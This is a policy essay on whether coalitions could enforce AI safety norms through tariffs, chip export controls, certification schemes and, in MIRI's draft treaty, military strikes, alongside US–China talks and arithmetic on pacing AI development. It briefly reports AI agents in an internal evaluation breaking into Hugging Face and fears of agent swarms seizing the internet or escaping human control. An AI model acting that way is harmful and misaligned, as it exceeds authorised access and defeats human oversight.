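In Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, members promised to consider restricting products that non-members made with the controlled chemicals but that no longer contained any, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC. In 1993 they decided this was not feasible. A customs laboratory can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but a clean circuit board looks the same whichever solvent the factory used. Anyone who wants to restrict goods made with the help of unsafe AI will have the same difficulty.

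### The climate club

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a more general version of this pressure for climate policy. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) starts from the failure of the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty with no trade penalty for countries that stayed out. In his plan, club members agree on a minimum carbon price, which each charges its own polluters through a tax or a permit scheme. They also put a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members.

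The Niskanen Center's *Potential challenges to a climate club* explains why Nordhaus considered a uniform tariff on all imports the simplest and most effective penalty. Taxing only the carbon in imported goods might seem fairer, but it would put little pressure on a country because most of its emissions come from things it never exports, such as heating and local transport.

Nordhaus tested the idea in a model that divides the world into 15 regions. Each region joins if it would be better off inside, given what the others do, and a club is stable if no region would gain by joining or leaving. Without penalties, the only stable clubs cut emissions very little. With a target price of $25 per tonne of carbon dioxide, a tariff of a few per cent brings in all or nearly all of the regions. At $50 the tariff has to be about 5%, and at $100 even a 10% tariff leaves some regions out. Higher target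 prices need higher tariffs because the cost of cutting emissions rises faster than the carbon price, while the harm done by a given tariff stays about the same.

The tariff also gives each member a reason to take part. In the model, members benefit from imposing a small tariff because outsiders lower their prices to keep selling. By contrast, a member that refuses to export chips loses the sale. If the same logic applies to AI, small penalties might persuade states to accept minor obligations such as reporting incidents, but persuading them to accept a long halt in frontier development would take a much larger penalty.

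No club has formed on this plan. Countries would first have to agree on a carbon price, and the Niskanen Center points out that estimates of the right price depend on a subjective judgement about how much to value future damage today. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules also generally forbid members to charge one another different tariffs for reasons like this. Nordhaus wanted governments to amend the rules to allow the tariff and prohibit retaliation against it. Otherwise, outsiders could respond with their own tariffs, which could erase the club members' gain. The tariff works best when the club is large, but the first few members would have to impose it on most of the world. The United States, whose market would have given the club much of its leverage, has never adopted a national carbon price.

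Governments have adopted parts of the idea. The G7 countries set up a Climate Club in 2022, but it has no penalty tariff and mainly helps members cooperate on cleaner industry. The EU went further on its own, without needing other countries to agree. It charges for the carbon emitted in making steel, cement and a few other goods imported since January 2026, and deducts any carbon price the producer has already paid abroad. This puts less pressure on a whole economy than Nordhaus's tariff would, but it rewards foreign governments for pricing carbon whether or not they have joined a club.

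### Sanctions against nuclear programmes

The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the threat of sanctions deters countries that depend heavily on the United States for trade or protection from starting nuclear weapons programmes. These countries are never sanctioned, so their restraint is not counted as a success. The countries that do get sanctioned are mostly ones that had little to lose or that underestimated how the United States would react. Miller therefore considers the apparently poor record of sanctions misleading, even though North Korea and Pakistan both built the bomb despite them.

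Miller's argument depends on the threat being credible. The threat became more credible in 1976 and 1977, when Congress passed laws cutting off aid to countries that traded in certain sensitive nuclear technology outside international safeguards. Taiwan, which relied on the United States for weapons and reactor fuel, gave up suspicious nuclear work under American pressure in the late 1970s, and again in 1988 after a senior scientist defected. The threat weakened in Pakistan's case. The United States cut off aid in 1979 but resumed it two years later because it wanted Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

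America's friends may instead have shown restraint because countries that depend on the United States often have its military protection too, and so have less need for a bomb. Dependence and protection tend to occur in the same countries, so their effects are hard to separate. Still, Miller's point about selection is a good reason not to judge threats only by the cases in which they had to be carried out. It also suggests that a coalition on AI should announce its penalty before a state has invested in the forbidden activity, because a government that has already built the data centres and promised its public the benefits has more to lose by backing down.

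North Korea is the clearest case of a government that pressure did not stop. In 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions within days and tightened them several times, but North Korea carried out five more tests by 2017. Its leaders seem to believe that the weapons keep them in power, so they have a great deal to gain from defiance. They could also make ordinary people bear most of the hardship from sanctions.

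The sanctions were only partly enforced. China, which accounts for most of North Korea's trade, never wanted to put enough pressure on its neighbour to risk the regime's collapse. Russia voted for the earlier sanctions but later bought North Korean shells and missiles for its war in Ukraine. In 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored violations.

### When other suppliers fill the gap

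Substitutes can make a penalty useless even when everyone who threatened it keeps their word. Let s be the share of the loss that other suppliers or customers make good. The leverage condition then becomes

p × L × (1 − s) > B.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state would gain 0.5% of its GDP by ignoring a safety norm, but would face a 50% chance that a coalition withholds goods in response, which would cost it 2% of GDP. The expected loss is 0.5 × 2% = 1%, twice the gain, so the threat is enough to deter the state. If other suppliers replace 60% of what the coalition withholds, the loss falls to 0.8% of GDP and the expected loss to 0.4%. This is less than the gain, so the state does better by ignoring the norm.

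In this example, the threat stops working once outsiders replace half of the goods. If they replace 60%, the coalition could restore deterrence by raising the chance of a penalty from 50% to more than 62.5%, perhaps by agreeing on the penalty in advance. It could also try to recruit the replacement suppliers. If they replace 80%, even a certain penalty would fail, because the remaining loss would be only 0.4% of GDP.

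The calculation treats all withheld goods as equally valuable, though they are not. If the target can use the replacements where it needs them most, replacing 60% of the goods may avoid more than 60% of the damage. Replacements that cost more or work less well have the opposite effect. The share the target can replace also tends to grow with time, because a state that expects to lose a supply has a reason to build its own. A strong threat may therefore become weak within five years, so coalitions usually want to control something hard to copy. In AI, most proposals focus on advanced chips.

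### Certifying countries

A group of researchers from universities, policy institutes and Microsoft put forward one of the most detailed proposals for trade pressure. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would work in roughly this order:

1. A group of states agrees on minimum safety standards and creates the organization.
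2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and gives a national regulator the power to enforce them.
3. The organization checks both the law and how well the regulator applies it, and certifies states that pass.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and may also refuse to export chips and other inputs to them.

The standards could include licences for anyone who trains a model with more than about 10²⁴ operations or runs a data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. National regulators would deal with the companies directly, which should reduce the fear that foreign inspectors will steal secrets. International nuclear inspections have raised the same fear. The plan leaves out military and intelligence systems, where the researchers expect slower progress.

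The procedure borrows from aviation, shipping and FATF's lists. It could also make enforcement a condition of certification, so that a country that kept buying from uncertified states would lose its own certificate. States would then have to coordinate to avoid enforcing the rules, which reverses the usual free-rider problem. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that such an agreement would be harder to start. It could also unravel quickly if a large market left, because the remaining members would have to choose between their certificates and trade with that market.

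Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could begin with a very partial consensus and use their trade policies to attract others. But a few small markets would attract little interest, and later members would have to join under standards the first members had already set. The proposal includes board seats for countries without frontier developers, a large role for outside experts, and help for states that can't afford their own inspectors to address this.

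The import ban would be harder to apply. An AI service sold under its developer's name is easy to trace to a country, but a car part designed with the help of an uncertified model is like the circuit board cleaned with CFCs, because the finished product doesn't show how it was made. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. Their phrase "goods whose supply chains embody AI" could eventually cover almost everything, and a ban that broad would be expensive for the members too. It seems more practical to limit the ban to AI models and services, and to rely on chip restrictions for the rest of the pressure.

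### A non-proliferation agreement for chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, relies almost entirely on restricting chip sales to put pressure on states. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that a new international AI agency had found to be following its safety rules. A state could regain access by complying. He models the agreement on Article III of the NPT, which forbids members to export nuclear material to non-nuclear states that do not accept International Atomic Energy Agency inspections.

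Belfield describes four phases. Members would first give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its movements in a registry. The registry could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Next, members would hold owners responsible for missing chips and carry out random audits. In the third phase, they would require security features in the chips, such as location verification. Access to chips would not depend on following the agency's rules until the fourth phase. This order is practical because governments that want to stop smuggling already have a reason to take the first steps, even if they never agree on the last.

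Substitution is difficult because very few companies can make the chips. Belfield writes that items on the nuclear suppliers' control list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, whereas many steps in chip production have between one and three. The companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so the plan needs only those five governments to take part at first. Chips also become outdated within a few years, so a state cannot simply stockpile them before it breaks the rules. The restrictions would not affect ordinary trade, because they would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips.

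Belfield mentions smuggling, training methods that need fewer chips, and domestically made chips as ways around the agreement. In 2024 he thought that smuggling was fairly small and that China was years if not decades away from making equivalent chips itself. The evidence on smuggling has since become more worrying. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network it accused of smuggling at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Huawei also sells its own AI chips in China. They are less capable than Nvidia's best, but even an imperfect substitute can take away much of the threat's force.

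His other worries are political. Like the NPT, the agreement would let some countries have a powerful technology and deny it to others. He expects large buyers without strong AI regulation, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, to resent it. China might see the agreement as another hostile measure, though he notes that it would offer China a way to regain access, which existing American controls do not.

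The plan also assumes that frontier AI will continue to need huge numbers of chips. If developers learn to train comparable models with far fewer chips, or with chips scattered across many small sites, refusing to sell them chips will not deter them.

### From export controls to force

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, thinks the danger from AI justifies much stronger pressure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, until researchers can make it safe. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of more than 16 top-end chips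 (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility.

The draft starts with export controls to keep chips from countries outside the coalition. A member accused of a breach by another member has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, and inspectors can demand access to a site within 24 hours. If the governing council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. Sanctions against members or outsiders could include trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans. A state could then appeal to the UN Security Council. The last resort is "Protective Actions", such as sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips, and military strikes on data centres.

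A state that left the agreement would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still be attacked if it later tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues justify these terms by citing North Korea, which left the NPT and faced sanctions that did not stop it from building nuclear weapons.

| | Trager and colleagues | Belfield | Scher and colleagues |
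|---|---|---|---|
| What a state must do | Pass and enforce laws that meet common standards | Follow an international agency's safety rules | Stop large training runs and accept monitoring |
| What it loses if it refuses | Sales of AI products, and possibly chips | Large purchases of the most advanced chips | Chips, then trade, assets and visas, and finally the data centres themselves |
| Who is needed at the start | A few large markets | The five places that dominate chip production | The United States and China |
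| Likely ways round it | AI hidden in the making of other goods | Smuggling, home-made chips, more efficient training | Small secret projects |

The case for force depends on how much harm a single failure would do. The world has lived with a nuclear-armed North Korea for twenty years. But if Scher and colleagues are right that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone, even one state that withstood sanctions and built it would endanger everyone, including its own people. The threat of force might also make force unnecessary, because a government that expects to lose its data centre has little reason to build it. Scher and colleagues argue that treaties often leave such threats unspoken, and that stating them openly makes a misunderstanding less likely. An explicit clause can also limit the use of force. Theirs forbids occupying territory or changing a regime,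 and requires the attacker to announce its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.

Many people who worry about AI do not accept the premise. Scher and colleagues themselves report that many experts put the risk of human extinction at around 10%, which they consider high enough. But a decision to attack would concern one particular project, which might be years from success or might never succeed. The attacker would have to compare the danger from that project with the danger of a war, and could only guess at both.

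The danger of war is serious. Members promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but an outsider has made no such promise and may hit back. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, responded by firing missiles at Israel and an American base in Qatar. A nuclear-armed state that lost a data centre it considered vital to its defence could respond far more destructively, or strike first if it expected the attack.

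The draft also lets a single member attack on what it considers credible evidence, with the council reviewing the attack afterwards. Sanctions are supposed to come first, except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", but an anxious government could apply that exception to almost anything in such a fast-moving field. The evidence could be wrong, as it was about Iraq's weapons in 2003, and a data centre is easier to misjudge than a weapons plant because the same building can be used to train a forbidden model or to answer ordinary questions. Requiring the council's approval before an attack would reduce this danger, but its first members, the United States and China, would both have to agree, so either could block an attack to protect the target.

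International law is another obstacle. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers extend this right to an attack that is about to happen, but training a model is not an armed attack, however dangerous the result might be. States that joined the treaty could agree to a different rule among themselves, but they could not take away the rights of states that stayed out.

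Evidence would become harder to get as training became more efficient. Sixteen chips that each perform 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would need about four years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations, so an undeclared group of that size poses little danger at first. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given ability fall by a factor of three each year. After two years, the same chips could train an equally capable model in a little over five months. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, which would require governments to track thousands of scientists. Because of these efficiency gains, later decisions about force would also concern smaller, less visible sites.

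An attack might not end the programme it targets. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put more money and people into a secret weapons programme. AI developers can copy their models and methods to another site before an attack, so destroying their chips may delay them only until they get new ones.

Export controls and sanctions can work without the threat of force. A coalition could adopt the earlier steps of the MIRI draft and leave out the last one, the threat of force, as Belfield and the certification plan do. It would then have to accept that a determined state might build superintelligence anyway. Whether that risk is acceptable depends mostly on how likely one thinks superintelligence is to be catastrophic.

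### What governments do now

Governments already restrict the supply of AI chips, but not to enforce safety guidelines. In October 2022 the United States began to block exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of that equipment, added their own controls the next year. Whether a sale needs a licence depends mainly on how powerful the chip is, where it is going, and who owns the buyer. Belfield describes the main purpose as limiting the ability of America's adversaries, particularly China, to buy or build such chips.

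Commercial interests have also shaped the controls. In August 2025 the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. In December President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, with the government taking 25%. Neither arrangement made access depend on how the Chinese buyers test their models. Taking a share of the revenue also makes it harder for the US government to argue that the chips are too dangerous to sell.

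A company can use chips that never enter its country by renting computing abroad. An American rule of November 2026 concerns data centres in third countries, where such arrangements are possible. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an earlier, complicated rule that sorted countries into three groups and offered larger chip allowances to data-centre companies that met strict security standards. The Trump administration dropped it in May, just before most of it was due to take effect. The rule rewarded companies for protecting chips and models from theft, but not for testing models for dangerous behaviour before releasing them.

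The San Francisco Declaration on supply chains has a similar emphasis. The wording that VOA quotes covers the "goods, software, materials, knowledge, components, and inputs" behind sensitive technology, along with infrastructure such as ports, power supplies and computer networks. The signatories want to act together against theft, smuggling, economic coercion and practices that distort markets. They also want to protect private investment and a "level playing field", but none of these aims requires a country's AI developers to carry out safety tests.

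The membership would not fit a safety agreement very well either. Of Belfield's five chip-producing places, the United States, Japan and South Korea signed, but the Netherlands and Taiwan did not. None of the six undisputed state signatories of the Paris Declaration on AI safety signed in San Francisco, though Japan and the United Kingdom, whose position on the Paris text is unclear, did. The governments that have promised to support safe AI are therefore mostly not the ones that control the chips. The Netherlands has made that promise and is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so it may be the best placed to connect the two groups.

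Existing chip controls may make safety pressure harder to apply. A Chinese developer faces the same restrictions whether it tests its models carefully or not at all, so the controls give it no reason to behave safely, whatever they do for security. They also leave the coalition with less to threaten, because it cannot cut off chips that buyers are already barred from having. To turn the controls into an incentive, the United States would have to offer to relax them in return for verified safety measures. Few American politicians would want to propose that, since better chips would also help China's armed forces.

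Starting with friendly buyers would be easier. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, provided that they met security and reporting requirements. Officials could also require anyone who trains a frontier model on such chips to let an outside evaluator test it before release. The buyers might well agree, because they want the chips badly. But they could fairly ask why the law does not require the same of American developers, which buy far more of these chips.

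## When the outsider is a leading power or cannot be reached

American officials can set conditions for buyers in the Gulf because those buyers badly want American chips. Nobody has similar leverage over the United States, and other countries have already used up much of their leverage over China. Pressure also fails against an outsider that can get what it wants before it suffers any loss, and against people whom nobody can identify or punish.

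### Two powers that can refuse

On 12 September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) urged companies and governments to slow the improvement of AI models. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him, according to the blogger Alberto. Two days later, President Trump called such efforts a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

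Trump lost very little by refusing. In theory, the Netherlands and Taiwan could do the most damage, because American developers depend on Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories. But they would lose their best customers by cutting off supply, and Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence. Nobody expects them to do it, so L in the leverage condition is close to zero in practice. Meanwhile, B looks enormous to Trump, who says that "whoever wins AI wins".

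China is more vulnerable to pressure from foreign suppliers, but it can retaliate. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers everywhere need.

Beijing's reply to Amodei was also hostile, but while Trump rejected the slowdown itself, Beijing mainly objected to the idea that China should be the one held back. Amodei's essay had combined the slowdown with a call to keep the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", though he also said that all parties should work together on AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Nobody with the power to deliver a mutual slowdown had offered one, so neither Guo nor the newspaper was turning one down.

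### What the talks have produced

The American and Chinese governments have discussed AI risks since a summit near San Francisco in November 2023. American officials went to Switzerland in 2024 to talk about AI that escapes human control. The Chinese delegation treated this risk as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Even so, in November 2024 both sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

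The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing until spring 2026, when the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. In September Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Trump told reporters at the time that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the dialogue and said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. The Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes him directly in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

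The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for stable relations, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, but there was no major breakthrough. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese account did not mention chips, although the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips abroad only three days earlier, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* points out. Three summits in one year have produced a promise to warn each other and a promise to talk about testing, but neither country has agreed to build anything more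 slowly.

Even the warning channel needs much work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on and employ technical staff to do it. An obvious incident to report would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

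### Reciprocal restraint

Pressure is meant to make refusal worse for the outsider. A reciprocal agreement relies instead on each side holding back only as long as the other does. Suppose two governments face the same payoffs as the two developers in the free-rider example. If neither can race alone for long, they are choosing between mutual restraint, worth 1 to each, and a race, worth 0 to each. Both then have reason to hold back even if no third party is strong enough to punish them.

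However, each government must be able to catch the other cheating. Suppose these amounts accrue every month for two years. A government that keeps the agreement gets 1 a month, or 24 in total. One that cheats gets 2 a month until the other notices and starts racing too, and nothing after that. Cheating therefore yields more only if it stays secret for more than 12 months. If a secret head start could bring a permanent advantage, even a few months of secrecy might be enough to make cheating worthwhile.

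The nuclear agreement of 2024 avoided this problem because neither government wanted software to launch its missiles, whatever the other did. Incident warnings avoid it for a similar reason. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei suggests starting with narrow agreements of this kind, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and perhaps moving later to a joint speed limit on AI that improves itself. He considers a complete global pause unlikely because compliance would be hard to verify.

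A speed limit would need inspections that neither country now accepts. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes a United Nations process to design these inspections, drawing on arms control agreements between rivals who distrusted each other. A UN body would look less like an American project to Chinese officials, but it couldn't make either power open its laboratories to inspectors. For now, reciprocal restraint offers more than pressure on matters where each side would probably behave well anyway, and it could do more only if verification improves.

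### Slowing down within a lead

Amodei's essay sets out three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access, so that outsiders can verify what it does.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

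He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, without halting training or technical progress. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of that time were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. After the Hugging Face break-in, he worried that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

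Amodei acknowledges a limit to the plan in a passage that the researcher Zilan Qian quotes. If democracies slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, Chinese projects that have not slowed down will overtake them.

Suppose the members of a pacing agreement are six months ahead and slow to 75% of their former pace, while outsiders keep theirs. After 24 months, the members have made the equivalent of 18 months' progress at their former pace and the outsiders have made 24, so the six-month lead is gone. In general, a lead of ℓ months lasts ℓ / (1 − f) months if members work at a fraction f of their former pace.

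Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts the American lead over China at three to six months, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts it at about six and a half. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the gap could grow to nine months as Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and to American models' outputs. Trump claimed in September that the lead was at least a year, "maybe a year and a half".

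| Estimate of the lead | Months until it is gone at 90% of the old pace | At 75% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindustan Times: 3 to 6 months | 30 to 60 | 12 to 24 | 6 to 12 |
| 80,000 Hours: 6.5 months | 65 | 26 | 13 |
| Tom's Hardware: up to 9 months | up to 90 | up to 36 | up to 18 |
| Trump: 12 to 18 months | 120 to 180 | 48 to 72 | 24 to 36 |

A gentler slowdown lasts longer, but the time gained before outsiders catch up always equals the lead. With a six-month lead, slowing to 75% of full speed gives safety researchers 24 months to prepare for models that would otherwise have arrived in 18. Slowing to 90% gives them 60 months instead of 54, also a gain of six. If outsiders keep their pace, a six-month lead can provide only half of the shortest delay that Amodei hopes for. This helps explain why he wants to widen the lead with export controls before negotiating with China, even though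 Beijing treats the controls as proof of bad faith.

### Would China slow down too?

An analysis for ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, challenges the assumption that outsiders would keep their pace. It describes Chinese developers as "drafting", like a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to face less wind. They train on the outputs of American models, the practice behind the distillation accusations. They also adopt methods that American laboratories have already shown to work, and buy the same training material months later at a fraction of the price.

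ChinaTalk concludes that China is 6 to 7 months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. This estimate combines a finding by Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, with one by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Epoch finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. IFP calculates the gap from computing power. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation closes about 6.5 months of that gap, which leaves about 6.5 months, close to the gap Epoch observed.

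Drafting makes a large difference to the arithmetic. Suppose that Chinese laboratories would be 13 months behind on their own, and that drafting always recovers half of that gap. The actual lead is then 6.5 months. If American companies slow to 75% and Chinese companies' own efforts continue at the old pace, after 24 months the gap without drafting shrinks from 13 months to 7 and the actual lead falls to 3.5 months. If drafting had no effect on China's pace, only half a month of the lead would remain. With drafting, the lead lasts 52 months and provides 13 months of extra time, just over the shortest delay that Amodei wants.

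ChinaTalk examines slowing down by limiting either the computing that companies may use or their use of AI to automate AI research. Either limit would take away a good part of the American lead, but probably not all of it. Each further step in capability takes several times as much computing, so giving some up shortens the lead less than one might expect. If a sixteenfold advantage in computing, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, American companies that gave up half their computing would lose a little over three months.

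The other way is to hold finished models back for longer while testing them. A six-month delay would also keep Chinese developers from learning from those models during that time, so the gap might stay the same or even widen. But capabilities inside American companies would keep growing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation, so a later release date would not have stopped them.

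Evidence on distillation is scarce, and the 13-month figure assumes that past links between computing and capability still hold. mtslive's *America First* suggested that pacing American companies would slow others too, but admitted that this was speculative and proposed measuring how much of each foreign model depends on what American models have already made public. The size of the gap is also uncertain. ChinaTalk's author would add about two months because American companies often use their best models internally for months before release.

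American companies are also trying to stop Chinese companies from distilling their models. Anthropic says that new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. Resellers still offer access to Claude in China, and a model that writes software has to show its customers the code, which competitors can learn from even when the model's reasoning is hidden. If the safeguards hold, the American lead should grow at first. But Chinese companies would then have to do more original research, and might no longer slow down when American ones do. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has already banned his AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he reportedly said that copying Claude would at best keep narrowing the gap and was unlikely to put ByteDance ahead.

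Self-improving AI could invalidate all of these figures, which assume that AI progresses at a roughly constant rate. If the leaders limit the use of AI to build better AI and a follower does not, the follower might make up 13 months in far less time. ChinaTalk notes that China is closest to the United States in coding, which makes up most of AI research.

The analysis makes a moderate slowdown look much safer for the American lead than it would in a simple race. It gives less support to a long slowdown, or to one that leaves followers free to automate their research.

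### How large a lead is enough?

Better estimates may not settle the argument. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer. She says the answer in practice is always "the larger, the better", and attributes this to a habit of finding another field in which China seems to be winning. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't replace missing chips. Similarly, of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, despite alarming stories about star researchers who return to China.

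Trump's statements in September illustrate her point. He argued against a slowdown both because it could let China eclipse the United States and because the United States was at least a year ahead. Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) adds that "leading in AI" has no agreed meaning. A slightly better model does not automatically bring military dominance, which also depends on factories, energy and allies.

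Some caution is still reasonable, because benchmarks can miss a secret project and a government that wrongly slows down may not get a second chance. But a government that sincerely wants to pace AI development could say in advance how large a lead it needs, who will measure it and what it will do once it has that lead. Without such a commitment, it is likely to treat each extra month of lead as a reason to seek another.

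### Actors whom nobody can find or hold

Most Chinese developers let anyone download the weights of their best models. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. Pressure on the developer therefore works only before the release. Chinese models are about six months behind American ones, so dangerous capabilities that appear in an American company's closed model could be available for download within a year.

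Beijing might prevent some of these releases for its own reasons. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* discusses how the Chinese government might respond when a Chinese company builds a model as good at hacking as Mythos. A co-founder of Z.ai predicted such a model for the end of 2026. The White House responded to Mythos with what the article calls a de facto system of prior approval. Beijing could adopt a similar system, since criminals could use a freely available model against Chinese hospitals and banks too.

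Small groups are even harder to pressure. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese experts, Kyle Chan writes that a few hundred dollars buys access to models that program better than nearly all human experts. Michael O'Hanlon points out that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that make other weapons easier to control. Even after an attack, investigators may not know who was responsible. A terrorist group also has no contracts, share price or reputation for safety to lose, so public naming can't hurt it and might help it recruit.

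Chip controls also weaken as training methods improve. MIRI's draft treaty relies on an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that needs 50,000 chips today would need about 1,850 in three years and about 200 in five. At 2 kilowatts per chip, those 200 chips would use 400 kilowatts, about as much as a few hundred American homes, so analysts would have little chance of finding the site in satellite photographs.

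MIRI acknowledges this risk, but argues that a country with few chips would need many years of research to make up for the shortage, and that its existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. This argument is more convincing for some dangers than for others. An old model may matter less for hacking once defenders have much better ones, but a model that can help design a pandemic virus stays dangerous even after far more capable models exist.

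A state can also hide its work or move it to a country outside an agreement, and heavier penalties can make this more attractive. Suppose a forbidden project is worth 3 to a government, the penalty if it is discovered is 10, and the chance of discovery is 40%. The expected loss is 4, so the government gives up the project. If spending 1 on concealment cuts the chance of discovery to 10%, the total expected loss is 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, and the government goes ahead in secret. A penalty of 25 would raise that total to 3.5 and deter the government again, but it would also justify spending more on concealment.

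A hidden project is likely to be more dangerous than an open one because no outside tester examines the model, fewer colleagues can spot a mistake, and the government has strong reasons to cover up an accident. The incentive to hide accidents could also ruin the US–China incident channel, since officials will delay an honest warning if they expect it to bring sanctions. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA normally avoid a penalty, and an AI channel could offer similar protection for accidents reported within a day or two.

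### Defences, benefits and law

When nobody can stop dangerous models from spreading, governments can at least limit the harm they do. O'Hanlon suggests screening people who order synthetic DNA, which someone making a virus might need. Chan proposes that the United States and China share information about people who try to misuse models, and agree on minimum safeguards so that attackers can't choose the less careful country's products. Amodei expects well-made AI systems to be among the best tools against carelessly built or malicious ones.

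The American lead also gives defenders time. If a freely available model will match today's best closed model in six months, defenders with early access have six months to find and repair the weaknesses it could exploit. Delaying the public release while giving hospitals and software makers access would give them longer. But many organizations take years to update their computers, and developing a vaccine is slower than fixing a program. Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese contributors to the Brookings collection, adds that many poorer countries lack the institutions to respond at all, and wants richer countries to help build them.

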